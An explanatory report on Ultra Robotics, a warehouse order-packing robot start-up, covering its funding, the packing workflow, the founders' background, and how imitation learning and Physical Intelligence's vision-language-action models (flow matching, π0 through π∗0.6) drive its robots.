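# Ultra Robotics and its $62 million funding for warehouse packing robots

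## The funding in brief, and the job the robots do

Ultra Robotics, a company in Brooklyn, New York, builds two-armed robots and leases them to warehouses, where they pack online orders for shipping. On 9 October 2026 it announced that it had raised $62 million and was deepening its partnership with Physical Intelligence, which supplies AI models for the robots. Ultra will spend the money on engineering and on deploying more robots, according to *Warehouse robot maker Ultra Robotics bags $62M* (Deutscher, 2026).

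Ultra raised the money in two rounds. It raised $12 million in a seed round, a start-up's early sale of shares to investors, and $50 million in a Series A, the larger sale that usually follows. Ultra keeps ownership of its robots and leases them, with support, for a recurring fee, a model called robots as a service. Customers pay once for installation and then every month, according to Roberts (2026) in *Ultra raises $62 million for fast-growing ‘robots as a service’ business*. Much larger companies are trying the same model. In November 2026 the logistics company GXO agreed to take up to 1,000 humanoid robots from the manufacturer Apptronik over four years on these terms, provided that trials succeed, according to Robotics & Automation News' *GXO and Apptronik plan rollout of up to 1,000 humanoid robots* (2026).

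### One order's way through the warehouse

Ultra installs its robots mainly at third-party logistics companies (3PLs), which store, pack and ship goods for other companies. A brand that sells clothes or cosmetics online may own no warehouse and rely on a 3PL to get its goods from the factory to the customer. Some 3PLs are giants such as DHL and FedEx, but many more are mid-sized or regional, or specialise in one type of product. Ultra's chief executive, Jon Miller Schwartz, said in The Next Next's *Revolutionizing Warehouse Automation with Jon Miller Schwartz of Ultra*, a podcast interview from about a year after the company's founding, that people still did all the packing by hand even at many of the large firms.

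Suppose a shopper orders a T-shirt and a glass jar of face cream. Goods like these reach the warehouse before the order does, often from overseas. Incoming containers tend to hold a mixture of goods, so workers sort the contents into bins that each hold one type of item, then store them. When the order arrives, a worker (in some warehouses a robot) fetches the T-shirt and the jar and puts them in a bin that the warehouse's software links to the shopper's name and address. Bringing different items together into one set or parcel is called kitting. The bin then moves to a pack station, the workbench where the items go into a bag, mailer or box.

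A typical station holds a barcode scanner, a screen, a label printer, a scale and a machine that cuts tape to length, by the description of Warehance, a supplier of warehouse software. At the bench, the packer goes through roughly these movements:

1. Take the items out of the bin.
2. Scan the barcodes, so that the software can compare the items with the order. Some warehouses set the software to print no shipping label until every item matches, an option that ShipStation's *Warehouse Management Built For Your Business* describes.
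3. Choose the packaging: a thin plastic bag (a "poly mailer"), a padded envelope or a box.
4. Pull the bag open, or fold the box into shape and tape its bottom.
5. Put the items in, folding the T-shirt if it is too large and padding the jar. Add the packing slip, which lists the contents, and any leaflet or sample that the seller wants in the parcel.
6. Seal the package.
7. Weigh it, print the label and stick it on flat, where a scanner can read it.
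8. Pass the parcel on to the place where the carrier collects it.

The steps and their order vary. A 3PL packs for many sellers, each with its own rules about branded tape, inserts and gift sets. According to its guide *Setting Up an Efficient Packing Station for Ecommerce Fulfillment*, DCL Logistics uses software that shows packers any special instructions for each order. Packing mistakes are expensive because nobody looks inside the parcel again before the customer does. Packman (2024), writing for the fulfilment company Stord, lists extra parcel fees, broken products and deliveries to the wrong person among the results.

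The job is also hard to staff. Packers stand all day and repeat the same motions to meet a daily collection deadline. *Ultra*, a profile by Y Combinator, the start-up programme that backed the company, includes the founders' 2024 launch post. The post describes a warehouse that hired 20 temporary workers for a day, of whom 15 came in the morning and five returned after lunch. This is a single anecdote from founders who sell packing robots, but accounts of Amazon's warehouses from years before Ultra existed also describe high turnover among packers.

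### Machines that bag and box

Large warehouses have had very fast packing machines for years. One is the CartonWrap, from the Italian firm CMC. A conveyor carries goods past a barcode scanner, and the machine folds a continuous strip of cardboard around them, cutting each box to fit its contents so that it needs no padding. In May 2019 Reuters reported on Amazon's use of the machine, in a story available in The Daily Star as *Amazon rolls out machines that pack orders and replace jobs*. Two people who had worked on the project said the machine made 600 to 700 boxes an hour, four to five times the rate of a human packer. It cost $1 million, plus running expenses. One person loaded the orders, another restocked cardboard and glue, and a technician cleared the occasional jam.

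Bagging machines can pack clothing and other soft goods. Pregis tells buyers in *Automated Mailing & Bagging Solutions* to expect about 8 to 12 bags a minute after adding one of its machines to a packing operation. Sealed Air's *AUTOBAG® Brand FloWrap Polybag Rightsizing Mailer System* advertises a more automated model that produces up to 30 a minute.

Such equipment pays for itself quickly where there is enough work. Amazon expected to recover the cost of each CartonWrap in under two years, and it has kept buying machines that build boxes to fit. In May 2025 it planned to install more than 70 across Europe within the year, according to *Will Amazon's Rollout Ignite Growth in the Right-Fit Boxing Solutions Market?*. A retailer described in Modern Materials Handling's *retailer eases labor shortages with auto boxer* earned back its investment in six months, after the machine took over the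 work of about 13 full-time packers on each shift.

Thirteen packers on a shift is already a big operation, though. A warehouse that ships 1,000 parcels a day would keep a CartonWrap busy for less than two hours. Even the smaller models are fairly large. The CVP Impack boxes up to 500 parcels an hour and replaces eight to sixteen manual stations, according to Material Handling 24/7's *cvp 500 automated packing system*. A regional 3PL with four benches ships far too few parcels to keep it busy. Ultra's founders called conventional warehouse automation "costly, rigid, and often underutilized", and for companies of this size these figures support that description. The purchase price is not always the obstacle. Packsize, a maker of packaging machines, supplies box-making equipment at little or no capital cost to customers who commit to buying its cardboard by subscription, according to its *Frequently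 Asked Questions*. So a warehouse could avoid a large outlay before anyone offered it a leased robot, but it still needed enough parcels of the right kind.

The range of orders the machines can box has widened over time. In 2019, the items in a multi-item order apparently had to be bagged together before the CartonWrap could box them, according to Supply Chain Digest's *Amazon Betting Big on Automating the Packing Process* (2019). The maker of the CVP machines now offers boxing for single or multiple items, hard or soft. But when it introduced an automatic feeder, it recommended the device for single, flat-bottomed boxes, according to Packaging Connections' *Sparck launches auto-infeed capability for CVP fit-to-size boxing systems*. Someone would still have to pick up our shopper's T-shirt and jar and arrange them on the belt. The machines measure, fold, seal, weigh and label, but people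 still do much of the handling of the goods. *Warehouse packing stations*, from the third-party logistics company Red Stag Fulfillment, accordingly recommends automated stations for large volumes of standardised products and manual ones for varied or irregular goods.

Human packing rates in the same sources vary widely. Amazon's figures imply around 150 boxes an hour for one person. Packaging-Labelling's *WebstaurantStore expands automation technology with three additional Sparck CVP Impack Solutions* reports that two packers at the restaurant supplier together managed about 64 units an hour without machines and about 400 with them. DHL equates the 960 boxes an hour of one of its packing lines with the output of up to 35 workers, or about 27 boxes each. Differences in the goods, and in how many of the eight steps each company counts, probably explain much of the spread. Any comparison between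 a robot and a human packer therefore depends on which packer is meant and what was in the parcels.

### Why robots could not simply take over the bench

Robots had made little progress with the rest of the job, though OSARO (2022), a robotics company, was already offering a robotic bagging cell that scanned, labelled and sealed items. OSARO said that in good conditions the cell could handle more than 350 items an hour and needed an operator's help less than 0.1% of the time. Ultra's staff therefore overstated the difficulty when they wrote, in a February 2026 article published by Physical Intelligence (2026), that order packing "has historically been impossible to automate with robots".

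OSARO's robot could take only items that weighed no more than 35 ounces (about a kilogram) and measured no more than 12 inches along any side. They had to come in sealed, airtight packaging, presumably because the robot lifted things by suction. They could not be fragile enough to need padding, and clothing had to be bagged already. The robot could not have packed either item in the order, because the T-shirt was loose and the glass jar would have needed padding.

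Conventional robots depend on restrictions like these. Engineers program the arm to move to particular positions and make sure the object is there every time. Schwartz learned at his previous company, a factory full of 3D printers, that a small change can stop such a system. The building warped slightly as the temperature changed with the seasons, and the robots stopped working.

At a pack station, the next order may hold a lipstick or a pair of boots, lying in the bin at any angle. Soft items are harder to handle than rigid ones. Six numbers are enough to describe a rigid box's position and orientation, and a program can calculate a grip from them. A crumpled T-shirt has no such short description, and its shape changes as soon as the gripper touches it. Plastic mailers are also soft. They lie flat with their two sides clinging together, and the robot has to part the sides and keep the mouth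 open while an item goes in. Figure, whose robots turn parcels over so that scanners can read them, reported in *Scaling Helix* that bags and padded envelopes fold, crumple and flex, which makes them harder to grasp and hides their labels. Its robots now handle this by changing their grip from one parcel to the next, which they learned to do from data.

Sellers also have their own packing rules. A worker who reads on the screen that a brand wants tissue paper and a thank-you card can just add them, but with a conventional robot, the warehouse has to call the engineers back for every such change. The robot also has to work with equipment designed for human hands. It must hold the mailer squarely in the sealer, wait for the label to come out of the printer, and respond sensibly when the label sticks to the gripper or the roll runs out. Ultra lists working with this external equipment among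 the main difficulties, along with the variety of items and workflows and the softness of the packaging.

Each of these problems might be solved by itself, but together they produce what engineers call a long tail, many unusual situations that are each too rare to be worth programming for. At a station that packs 100 orders an hour, a surprise in one order out of a hundred stops the work about once an hour, and someone has to walk over and fix it. A robot that needs that much attention saves little labour. Ultra trains its robots on recorded examples of the work, so that they improve as the data accumulates and engineers no longer have to foresee every case.

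## 2024 to 2025: from a first trained robot to work in customers' warehouses

Three of Ultra's four founders had already run robots in a factory of their own. Jon Miller Schwartz, Max Friefeld and Oliver Ortlieb co-founded Voodoo Manufacturing, which opened in Brooklyn in 2015 and made plastic parts to order on rows of desktop 3D printers. Whenever a printer finished, somebody had to replace the plate holding the part with an empty one. Employees spent up to 15% of their time on this, according to *Voodoo Manufacturing Tells Us About Automating 3D Printing With Project Skywalker* (2017), an article about the robot Voodoo built to change the plates.

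Voodoo chose a UR10, an arm made by Universal Robots that can work near people without a cage. Nine printers stood within its reach on server racks. A hopper supplied clean plates, and the arm set the full ones down on a track for an employee to collect. The team planned the arm's path to and from each of these places. When a print finished, Voodoo's software sent the arm a message identifying the printer. The next print started once the arm had changed the plate. Friefeld said his team had to solve "many edge cases and unforeseen problems." One night, the arm kept the printers supplied for 14 hours unattended.

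If a rack shifts, an arm like this still goes to where the plate used to be. Voodoo's arm may have been among the robots that stopped when seasonal changes warped the company's building, though Schwartz did not name the system that failed. When Voodoo was still growing and its factory had 160 printers, Friefeld told Supply Chain Dive that "historically robots are rigid, humans are flexible." He hoped that one arm would eventually serve 100 printers, and he planned to cut costs by 90% within a few years.

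The factory grew to more than 250 printers, according to Y Combinator's *Voodoo Manufacturing*. The company went bankrupt in August 2020 after raising $6.7 million, as *Voodoo Manufacturing Acquired, to Be Resurrected as a 3D Printing Zombie?* reported. In a closing statement quoted by TCT Magazine, the company wrote about the pandemic, during which it had switched to making face shields. The founders did not blame the bankruptcy on their robots, which may have been fragile.

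The three had learned a different lesson, about markets, from their first company. All three studied at Harvey Mudd College in California, and in 2012 they started Layer By Layer, an online marketplace of designs for customers to 3D print. MakerBot, a leading maker of desktop 3D printers, bought the company in 2014, and Voodoo began as a MakerBot spin-off a year later. In *This MakerBot spin-off just launched a commercial 3D-printing service* (Zaleski, 2015), Friefeld said that Layer By Layer's market had been very small and had grown too slowly.

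### A product that robot makers would not buy

After Voodoo, Friefeld joined the Boston Consulting Group, where he worked on large logistics networks and on sales plans for robotics companies. Schwartz worked at the AI company Arena, where Chetan Parthiban, Ultra's fourth founder and chief scientist, had been one of the first machine learning scientists. Early in 2024, Schwartz left his job and proposed to Friefeld and Ortlieb that they start a third company together.

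Most of what is known about the following year comes from Schwartz's interview with The Next Next. He said Ultra had incorporated about a year earlier and had settled on its direction the previous June, nine months before the interview, so the interview took place around March or April 2025.

The founders wanted to work in robotics but hoped to avoid making robots, because hardware had already caused them trouble. They spent about three months talking to as many people in the industry as they could, looking for something to sell as software alone, such as tools for managing a group of robots.

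The potential customers, robot makers, were not buying. Companies that controlled robots with trained neural networks had existed for two years at most. They were busy in the lab but had few robots in the field, so they had little need yet for software to manage them. Most also wanted to do everything themselves. They designed their own actuators (the motors and gears that move a robot's joints), assembled their own machines and wrote their own control software. Schwartz was not sure how much of this was due to the temperament of people who start robotics companies.

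The idea may have come too early. By the time of the interview, Schwartz saw new suppliers appearing at every level of the industry, though he still thought it was hard to sell to. Ultra became the kind of customer it had failed to find, since it buys standard arms and later began running its robots on AI models from Physical Intelligence.

If nobody would buy software for robots, the founders would have to build the robots and sell the robots' work. Schwartz knew this was risky. He repeated an industry joke about people who love robots, have a hammer and go looking for nails, and said many robotics companies of the past two decades had failed this way. The joke partly fits Ultra, because its founders chose robotics before they chose a task, but they spent three months asking about demand before they built anything.

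They decided on order packing around June 2024. Friefeld had consulted on work involving the US Postal Service, Amazon Robotics and AutoStore, a maker of automated storage systems, so the team knew something about logistics. The market was large and growing, unlike the one for printable designs. Online shopping had grown for years and jumped during the pandemic. The largest warehouse operators already used robots widely, but most other warehouses had little or no automation.

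Packing also suits the machine they had in mind, because the packer stands in one spot and moves things from one place to another, which a pair of arms can do without legs or wheels. Schwartz said warehouses have several other tasks with the same structure, which Ultra could take on a few years later.

The founders' other argument was the shortage of workers. In the launch post on their Y Combinator profile, they put it at more than 1.3 million people across the United States. That number covers the whole economy, so it is weak evidence of a shortage of packers. In the post's story about temporary workers, five of 20 came back after lunch. According to a summary of a later interview by NextView Ventures, one of Ultra's investors, it was five of 28. The two versions may concern different days or different warehouses.

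Ultra spent the summer of 2024 in San Francisco with Y Combinator, which had also backed Layer By Layer and Voodoo. Startup Intros (2024), a website that collects launch posts, dates Ultra's to 20 August. At that point the founders offered to automate both packing and returns, and they invited both third-party logistics companies (3PLs) and large brands with their own warehouses to contact them. By spring 2025 they had dropped returns for the time being, and Schwartz described order packing as their only focus.

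### How a robot learns from demonstrations

For the first few months the founders left the design of a product aside and worked on the AI. They thought it the least mature part of the plan, and they wanted to know whether a trained robot could do a task reliably. They used imitation learning, which means training a policy to reproduce the actions recorded in human demonstrations. A policy is the trained program that turns what a robot senses into its next movements. In its simplest form, the method works like this:

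1. A person performs the task through the robot by teleoperation, controlling its movements directly, on site or from a distance. A common way to do this is to move a second pair of arms by hand while the robot's arms copy them.
2. A computer records everything and divides the recording into short time steps. Each step yields a pair, made up of an observation (what the cameras recorded at that moment) and an action (the position to which the person then moved the arm and gripper).
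3. The policy, a neural network, receives an observation and calculates an action of its own. Before training, this is little better than a random movement.
4. A formula called the loss measures how far the calculated action lies from the recorded one.
5. The training program adjusts the numbers inside the network a little so that the loss falls. It repeats this over all the pairs, many times.
6. The robot then runs alone. The cameras supply new observations, and the policy supplies the actions.

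A simple version of the loss is

L = (1/N) × Σ ‖π(oᵢ) − aᵢ‖²

Here N is the number of recorded pairs, oᵢ is the observation in pair i, aᵢ is the action the person took, and π(oᵢ) is the action the policy calculates for the same observation. The double bars stand for the distance between the two actions. Squaring this distance makes large deviations count far more than small ones. If the person turned a joint to 40 degrees, the squared error is 1 when the policy calculates 41 degrees and 9 when it calculates 43.

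Schwartz compared the approach to a chatbot. A language model learns to predict the next piece of a word from the text before it. Ultra's networks use the same basic design, the transformer, to predict an arm's next position from camera images. The comparison is sound for the network, but training data for robots is harder to obtain. Developers of language models could collect text from the internet, while nobody had a comparable store of recorded robot movements, so somebody has to produce each hour of it.

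The formula measures only how closely the robot's movements resemble a person's, not whether the T-shirt ended up in the bag. A policy can match the recordings closely on average and still fail every time, for instance because it closes the gripper just before the fingers reach the cloth. Also, if the demonstrator sometimes reached around the left side of a jar and sometimes around the right, the path with the smallest squared error lies in between, and the hand hits the jar. Engineers therefore often use more elaborate losses that let the network represent several good actions and choose one.

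The best-known weakness appears when the robot starts to act on its own. During training, every observation comes from a recording of a person doing the job properly. Once the robot runs, its own actions affect what its cameras record next. If the gripper ends up a centimetre too far to the left, the view differs slightly from anything in the recordings, so the next action is a little less reliable and may take the arm further off. After a few seconds the robot can be in a situation that its data don't cover, such as a jar lying on its side against the wall of the bin. Skilled demonstrators make this worse because they rarely make mistakes, so their recordings rarely show how to recover from one.

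A robot's ability to recover from slips matters more as tasks get longer. Suppose a task takes T steps, and at each step the robot has a chance ε of a slip that carries it outside familiar situations. If it can recover at once, it spends about ε × T steps in trouble on average. If it can never recover, each slip spoils all the remaining steps, and the average is about ε × T² ÷ 2. For example, a ten-second movement at ten steps a second takes 100 steps. If the chance of a slip is one in 1,000 at each step, a robot that recovers spends about 0.1 steps in trouble on average, and one that cannot recover spends about five. Doubling the length of the movement doubles the first number and roughly quadruples the second. Real robots fall somewhere between these extremes, but this is why a policy that looks excellent step by step can still fail at long tasks.

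The usual remedy is better training data. Demonstrators can deliberately start from awkward positions so that the recordings show how to recover from them. Alternatively, the robot can run by itself while a person takes over when it goes wrong. The developers add these corrections to the training set, which then covers the situations the robot actually gets into.

Schwartz told The Next Next that with trained networks "you don't need to cover every possible edge case". This is true in that nobody has to write a rule for each one, but the recordings still have to include something similar enough. A policy trained on a thousand crumpled shirts can probably handle another, though that training may not help with the first item in a glass jar.

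### Two hours of recordings

In the August 2024 launch post, the founders presented a policy they had trained this way to pick up objects. They had recorded about two hours of teleoperation on a set of research arms. The network received images from two colour cameras and output positions for the arm's joints and gripper ten times a second. The founders described the robot as fully autonomous and pointed to behaviour it had learned from the examples without explicit programming.

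If Ultra recorded at ten steps a second, the rate at which the policy later ran, the two hours of recordings contain about 72,000 pairs of observation and action. With two cameras, that makes about 144,000 images, though images taken a tenth of a second apart are almost the same. If each pick took ten seconds, the policy learned from about 720 picks.

This was a respectable result for a team of four in its first months. It meant that they had the whole chain working, from teleoperation and recording to a network that moved real arms using only camera images, and that they could teach a robot a new movement with an afternoon of demonstrations plus training time. At Voodoo, the team had needed to plan every path in advance.

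The founders published no success rate, so the robot in the video may have picked up the object nearly every time or only in the takes they chose to show. They also did not say whether it could handle objects that were not in the recordings, or how its speed compared with a person's.

The task, taking items out of the bin, was also only the first of the eight steps at a pack station. It is short, which limits the damage from accumulating errors. Opening a plastic mailer, filling it and handling the label take longer, and each step depends on the result of the one before. A robot that works in a lab for the length of a video also doesn't have to cope with a full shift, changing light or a printer that runs out of labels.

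### The first robots at customers' benches

Y Combinator and NextView Ventures jointly led Ultra's seed round in September 2024, according to Deutscher. The founders returned to New York and shifted their focus from the AI to customers. They wanted to find out whether warehouses would pay for a packing robot, and whether Ultra could build one that was cheap and fast enough. By the time Schwartz spoke to The Next Next in spring 2025, several of their robots were packing orders every day in customers' warehouses. NextView Ventures says the first deployments came six months after the start, which would be around December 2024 if counted from the decision in June.

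Schwartz remarked that six months is very little time for an industrial robot. Ultra could move that quickly because it bought its hardware off the shelf. He believed that existing arms were good enough, and that most of the remaining work and value lay in the software and in getting the robots to work well for customers. Voodoo had been based on a similar idea. In The Bridge's *Voodoo Manufacturing*, Schwartz said that people saw desktop printers as toys, but that a factory could make saleable parts with them if it found the right applications.

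Schwartz acknowledged that standard hardware has limits. He compared the dexterity of the most advanced robots to that of a child between six and twelve months old, who can grab an object, turn it a little and put it down somewhere else. His three-year-old daughter could take a card off the top of a deck, though not every time. He said robots lacked hands fine enough to use small tools or reach into tight spaces, and that better software alone would not fix this.

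Ultra got around part of the problem by placing other machines at the bench to support the packing, and Schwartz credited them with much of the speed. He did not say what they were. Bagging machines that hold a mailer open and then seal it would be the obvious choice, since the trained arms would then only have to handle the goods.

Ultra's customers were 3PLs. At small and medium-sized ones, it dealt with the owner, the top executives or the head of operations, who has to get every parcel out before the carrier's truck leaves. Large companies often have a department that finds and tests new technology, and Ultra approached that department first. Schwartz's main selling point was that managers who can't be sure how many people will turn up tomorrow can count on a robot for roughly the same number of packages every day of the week.

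One customer used the robots for bulk packing, where they packed large numbers of the same product every day. The people who had done this work moved to more complicated orders and to organising the shelves. Bulk packing was a sensible first job for a trained robot because, when the item never changes, the robot rarely encounters a situation its data do not cover and can learn from a small set of demonstrations. But it is also the part of packing that conventional machines handle best, and success at it does not establish that the robots can pack the mixed orders that Ultra described as its real market.

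### Slower than people, at 200 packages an hour

Schwartz told The Next Next that the robot was slower than a person, though he thought it was not far behind. "Our robot is subhuman," he said. With the helper machines, it had recently reached about 200 packages an hour, or one every 18 seconds.

The figures from DHL and Amazon imply 27 to 150 boxes an hour for one person. If Ultra's robots were slower than people at 200 an hour, those people must have been very fast.

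The likely explanation is the type of work. Those figures are for boxes, which take longer than bags, and Ultra's robots apparently had machines to help with much of the packaging. A person with the same equipment would also be much faster. Pregis expects a rate equivalent to 480 to 720 bags an hour with one of its bagging machines. Ultra's 200 an hour is indeed slow by comparison, and it is also below the 350 items an hour of OSARO's more restricted bagging cell.

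The number of packages the robot finishes in an hour also depends on the orders. Schwartz said single, small items that are easy to grasp go faster than several items or large, floppy ones that the robot has to fold. He did not say which kind of order produced the figure of 200 packages an hour. He spoke of having hit that number, which suggests a good hour more than an average over weeks. He gave no error rate and did not say how often a person had to step in.

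A later figure is a reason to treat the rate of 200 packages an hour with caution. In October 2026, Deutscher reported that Ultra claimed up to 1,000 items a day for one robot. At 200 an hour, a robot would finish 1,000 single-item packages in five hours. Spread over an eight-hour shift, 1,000 a day is 125 an hour, and over two shifts it is about 63. The two figures are not strictly comparable, because one counts packages and the other items, and the later robot also did other kinds of work. Still, if Ultra's robots had kept up 200 packages an hour all day, even a year and a half earlier, the company would have had reason to advertise more than 1,000.

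A slow robot can still be worth having because it can work a second shift, and Ultra aimed to charge about as much as one worker costs for one shift. Schwartz also expected the robot to get faster, since his team had spent hardly any time on speed.

### Collecting data through 2025

The plan for getting faster was to deploy as many robots as possible. More robots would record more data, which would improve the policies and make the robots easier to sell. The founders had already written in 2024 that having robots do useful work in real warehouses was the quickest way to collect data at scale.

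One robot working an eight-hour shift produces 288,000 time steps at ten a second, four times as many as the founders had for the picking policy in their first demonstration. It also handles real goods in the lighting and disorder of a working warehouse.

More recordings do not always make a better policy, because a robot trained on its own movements learns to repeat what it already does, including its faults. The valuable parts show something new, such as a product the robot has not handled before or a failure that a person then corrects. Someone has to find those parts among thousands of hours of routine work or make sure that a person is on hand when they occur. Ultra may learn more from a few robots that fail often in front of an attentive operator than from many that pack the same product all day. Its strategy therefore depends on which warehouses it chooses and how it handles failures,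 as well as on how many robots it has.

Public information about the rest of 2025 is thin and comes from Ultra or its investors. NextView Ventures' interview with Schwartz and Friefeld apparently dates from 2025, since its summary mentions 13 years of partnership, counted here from 2012. By then several robots were bringing in revenue, less than a year after the company had begun with only a concept. Schwartz also appeared in *AI-Powered Warehouse Robots Redefining Order Packing*, an episode of The New Warehouse Podcast available by 22 December 2025. He explained why packing had been the right place to start and discussed throughput and the return on a customer's investment, but the published description gives no figures.

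In an undated advertisement for a senior machine learning engineer on Y Combinator's site, Ultra again said it had several robots earning revenue in American warehouses and was working towards hundreds of deployments over the next couple of years. The useful skills it listed included imitation learning, training runs of more than 1,000 hours on graphics processors, and compressing and storing large amounts of video.

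## 2025 to February 2026: running the robots on Physical Intelligence's models

Ultra trained its first policy, in the summer of 2024, entirely on two hours of recordings. The robots in its customers' warehouses came to run on much larger models from Physical Intelligence, which trains them on data from many robots and lets other companies adapt them to particular jobs. In February 2026 Physical Intelligence published an account in which Ultra's staff described their experience with three generations of these models, π0, π0.5 and π0.6, but did not say when they began using them. Physical Intelligence introduced π0 in October 2024, shortly before Ultra's first deployments.

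Starting from such a model eases the shortage of robot data. Black, Brown and colleagues reported in *π0* (2024) that their model learned from more than 10,000 hours of robot recordings during pre-training, the broad first stage of training. That is 5,000 times as much as Ultra had for its first policy. The recordings covered seven kinds of robot and 68 tasks, and the team added a public collection with data from 22 robots. Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) then continues the training on demonstrations of one task or one robot, in Ultra's case packing orders.

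The combination also helps the robot recover from mistakes, which recordings of skilled demonstrators rarely show. A large, mixed collection contains many mistakes and recoveries, but a policy trained only on that collection works slowly and unreliably. Black and colleagues combined the two so that the robot would normally move like the best demonstrators but could use other movements when something went wrong.

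### How a VLA turns a picture into a movement

π0 and its successors are vision-language-action models (VLAs), neural networks that take camera images and a written instruction and output robot movements. At a pack station, one cycle would go roughly like this:

1. Two or three cameras take pictures of the bench. The robot's computer combines them with an instruction, such as "put the T-shirt in the mailer", and the current angles of the joints.
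2. A vision-language model, which has already learned from pictures and text on the web, processes the pictures and the instruction. The one in π0 has 3 billion parameters, the numbers that training adjusts.
3. A smaller network, the action expert, uses the larger network's intermediate results to produce an action chunk, a short sequence of future positions for the joints and grippers. In π0 this network has 300 million parameters, and each chunk holds 50 positions.
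4. The arms carry out the chunk, or the first part of it, and the cycle starts again with new pictures.

The vision-language model supplies knowledge that would be expensive to collect with robots. It was trained on many captioned pictures of shirts and jars, so the policy can match the word "T-shirt" to a crumpled shirt before anyone demonstrates how to pick one up. But captions contain little about how to pull apart the sides of a plastic mailer, so the policy has to learn that from robot recordings.

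Two arms, each with six joints and a gripper, need 14 numbers to describe one position, so a chunk of 50 positions contains 700 numbers. π0 controls robots at up to 50 positions a second, and at that rate a chunk covers one second. Ultra's 2024 policy chose one position at a time and made 100 decisions in a ten-second movement. A policy that carries out whole one-second chunks makes ten, so small errors have fewer chances to accumulate.

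The disadvantage is that the robot doesn't react during a chunk. If the mailer slips out of the gripper after a tenth of a second, the arms still carry out the remaining nine tenths of a second as planned. *π0.7* (2026) notes that developers often have the robot carry out only the beginning of each chunk before it calculates a new one.

### Flow matching: from random numbers to an action chunk

The π models use a method called flow matching, which avoids the averaging that sends a hand into the jar when some demonstrators reach around its left side and others around its right. It starts from random numbers and turns them into a chunk in several small steps. Training works as follows:

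1. The training program takes a chunk A from a recording and draws a chunk ε of random numbers, or noise, of the same size.
2. It picks a number τ between 0 and 1 and mixes the two: X = τ × A + (1 − τ) × ε. At τ = 0 the mixture is pure noise, and at τ = 1 it is the recorded chunk.
3. The network receives the mixture, τ and the observation o (the pictures, the instruction and the joint angles). From these it calculates a direction v.
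4. The program adjusts the network to bring v closer to A − ε, the direction that leads from the noise to the recorded chunk.

The loss is

L = average of ‖v(X, o, τ) − (A − ε)‖²

where the average runs over many recorded chunks, noise samples and values of τ. Black and colleagues drew low values of τ more often, so that the network got more practice with noisy mixtures.

When the robot is working there is no recorded chunk to aim at. Its computer draws fresh noise and follows the network's directions from τ = 0 to τ = 1. For π0 it takes ten steps of size δ = 0.1, each by the rule

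new X = X + δ × v(X, o, τ)

For example, suppose the correct position of one joint is 0.8, on a scale from −1 to 1, and the noise is −0.4. The direction from noise to action is 0.8 − (−0.4) = 1.2. With τ = 0.25, the network receives the mixture 0.25 × 0.8 + 0.75 × (−0.4) = −0.1 and should output 1.2. If it outputs 1.2 at each of ten steps, each step adds 0.12, so the number goes from −0.4 to −0.28, then to −0.16, and reaches 0.8 after the tenth step.

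The π0 paper prints the direction with the opposite sign, as ε − A, and the π0.5 paper repeats it. With the π0 paper's own step rule, this would take the number from −0.4 to −1.6, away from the correct position. The sign is probably reversed because the released code counts time the other way. *pi0 / pi0.5 代码阅读笔记*, a set of notes on that code, explains that it uses 1 for pure noise and 0 for the finished action, and takes negative steps. ε − A is correct under those conventions. The method is sound, but programming the formulas exactly as printed will make the robot move the wrong way.

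In the jar example, −0.8 can stand for the route around the left and 0.8 for the route around the right, with half the demonstrators choosing each. If a perfectly trained network starts from a noise value of 0.5, it first moves the value towards the middle, because a noisy mixture could belong to either route. Halfway through, the value is about 0.31. As the share of noise falls, a positive value fits the right-hand route much better than the left-hand one, and the remaining steps take it to 0.8. A start at −0.5 ends at −0.8. The random starting point therefore determines which route the hand takes, and both routes avoid the jar.

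### What each generation changed

In a 2024 comparison, π0 beat OpenVLA, Octo, ACT and Diffusion Policy on every task when all five models were fine-tuned on the same data, according to *Household Help*. Physical Intelligence has since replaced π0 several times.

π0.5, from April 2025, was meant to work in places it had no recordings of. Black, Brown and colleagues (2025), in *π0.5*, trained it to clean kitchens and bedrooms with a robot on wheels. Only 2.4% of the examples in the first stage of training showed such a robot doing housework. The rest came from other robots, from pictures and text on the web, and from examples of how to divide a job into parts. The model first writes down the next subtask, such as "pick up the plate", and then calculates a chunk for it. After training on recordings from 104 locations, it did about as well in unfamiliar test homes as a version that had trained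 on recordings from those very homes. When the team left out the data from other robots, performance dropped clearly.

This result is encouraging for Ultra because every new customer brings an unfamiliar site and unfamiliar goods, and because packing divides naturally into subtasks. But the tests used household tasks and gave partial credit, so a robot that put half the dishes in the sink got about half marks. Ultra's customers need parcels fully packed, and partial completion would not help them.

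π0.6 followed in November 2025. It has a larger vision-language model with 4 billion parameters and an action expert almost three times as big, and its pre-training included more robot data. OpenTau, an independent reconstruction of the model in open code, lists two further changes. Each side of the input images doubled from 224 to 448 pixels, which gives the network four times as many pixels to work with, and the number of flow-matching steps fell from ten to five. Larger images should help a robot find the edge of a transparent bag, and fewer steps shorten the calculation before each movement. Even without fine-tuning for particular tasks, π0.6 had higher success rates and throughput than π0.5, according to *Pi06 summary*, a digest of the model's technical description.

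Harder tasks still required fine-tuning, and even then the robot often failed. In December 2025 Physical Intelligence tested π0.6 on a series of household challenges that it called the Robot Olympics. One was to open a thin plastic bag for dog waste. According to eWeek's *The Robot Olympics Put Household Chores to the Test*, the bag blocks the view of the cameras on the robot's wrists at the worst moment. Opening a plastic mailer is a similar problem. *Where Autonomy Works* (Rivière and Denain, 2026), a survey for the research institute Epoch AI, reports that the robot succeeded about 52% of the time across the challenges, with under nine hours of recordings for most of them. Ultra has a narrower job and can collect far more recordings for it.

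### Learning from practice

Physical Intelligence has said that with demonstrations alone, it isn't hard to get a robot to succeed half the time, but it is very hard to get it to succeed every time. To address this, the company developed π∗0.6, a version of π0.6 that also learns from its own attempts and from people's corrections. In *π∗0.6*, Amin, Aniceto and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned the model on demonstrations and then let it practise. People marked each attempt as a success or a failure, and in some attempts they took over to correct a mistake, which is called an intervention.

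A separate network, the value function, learned from these attempts to estimate how many time steps remained until the task was finished. With its estimates, the training program could judge any stretch of movement:

advantage = steps remaining before − steps remaining after − steps used

Suppose the value function estimates that 400 steps remain in the task when the robot starts to fold a flap of a cardboard box. The fold takes 50 steps, and afterwards the estimate is 320. The advantage is 400 − 320 − 50 = 30, so the robot is 30 steps ahead of the first estimate. If the robot instead fumbles for 50 steps and bends the cardboard, and the estimate rises to 450, the advantage is 400 − 450 − 50 = −100.

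The program labels a stretch "positive" if its advantage is above a threshold for the task, and "negative" otherwise. Human corrections are always labeled "positive". The policy trains on all the stretches, with the label as part of its input, and the robot then runs with the label set to "positive". Failed attempts are useful too, because the network learns from them which movements go with the "negative" label.

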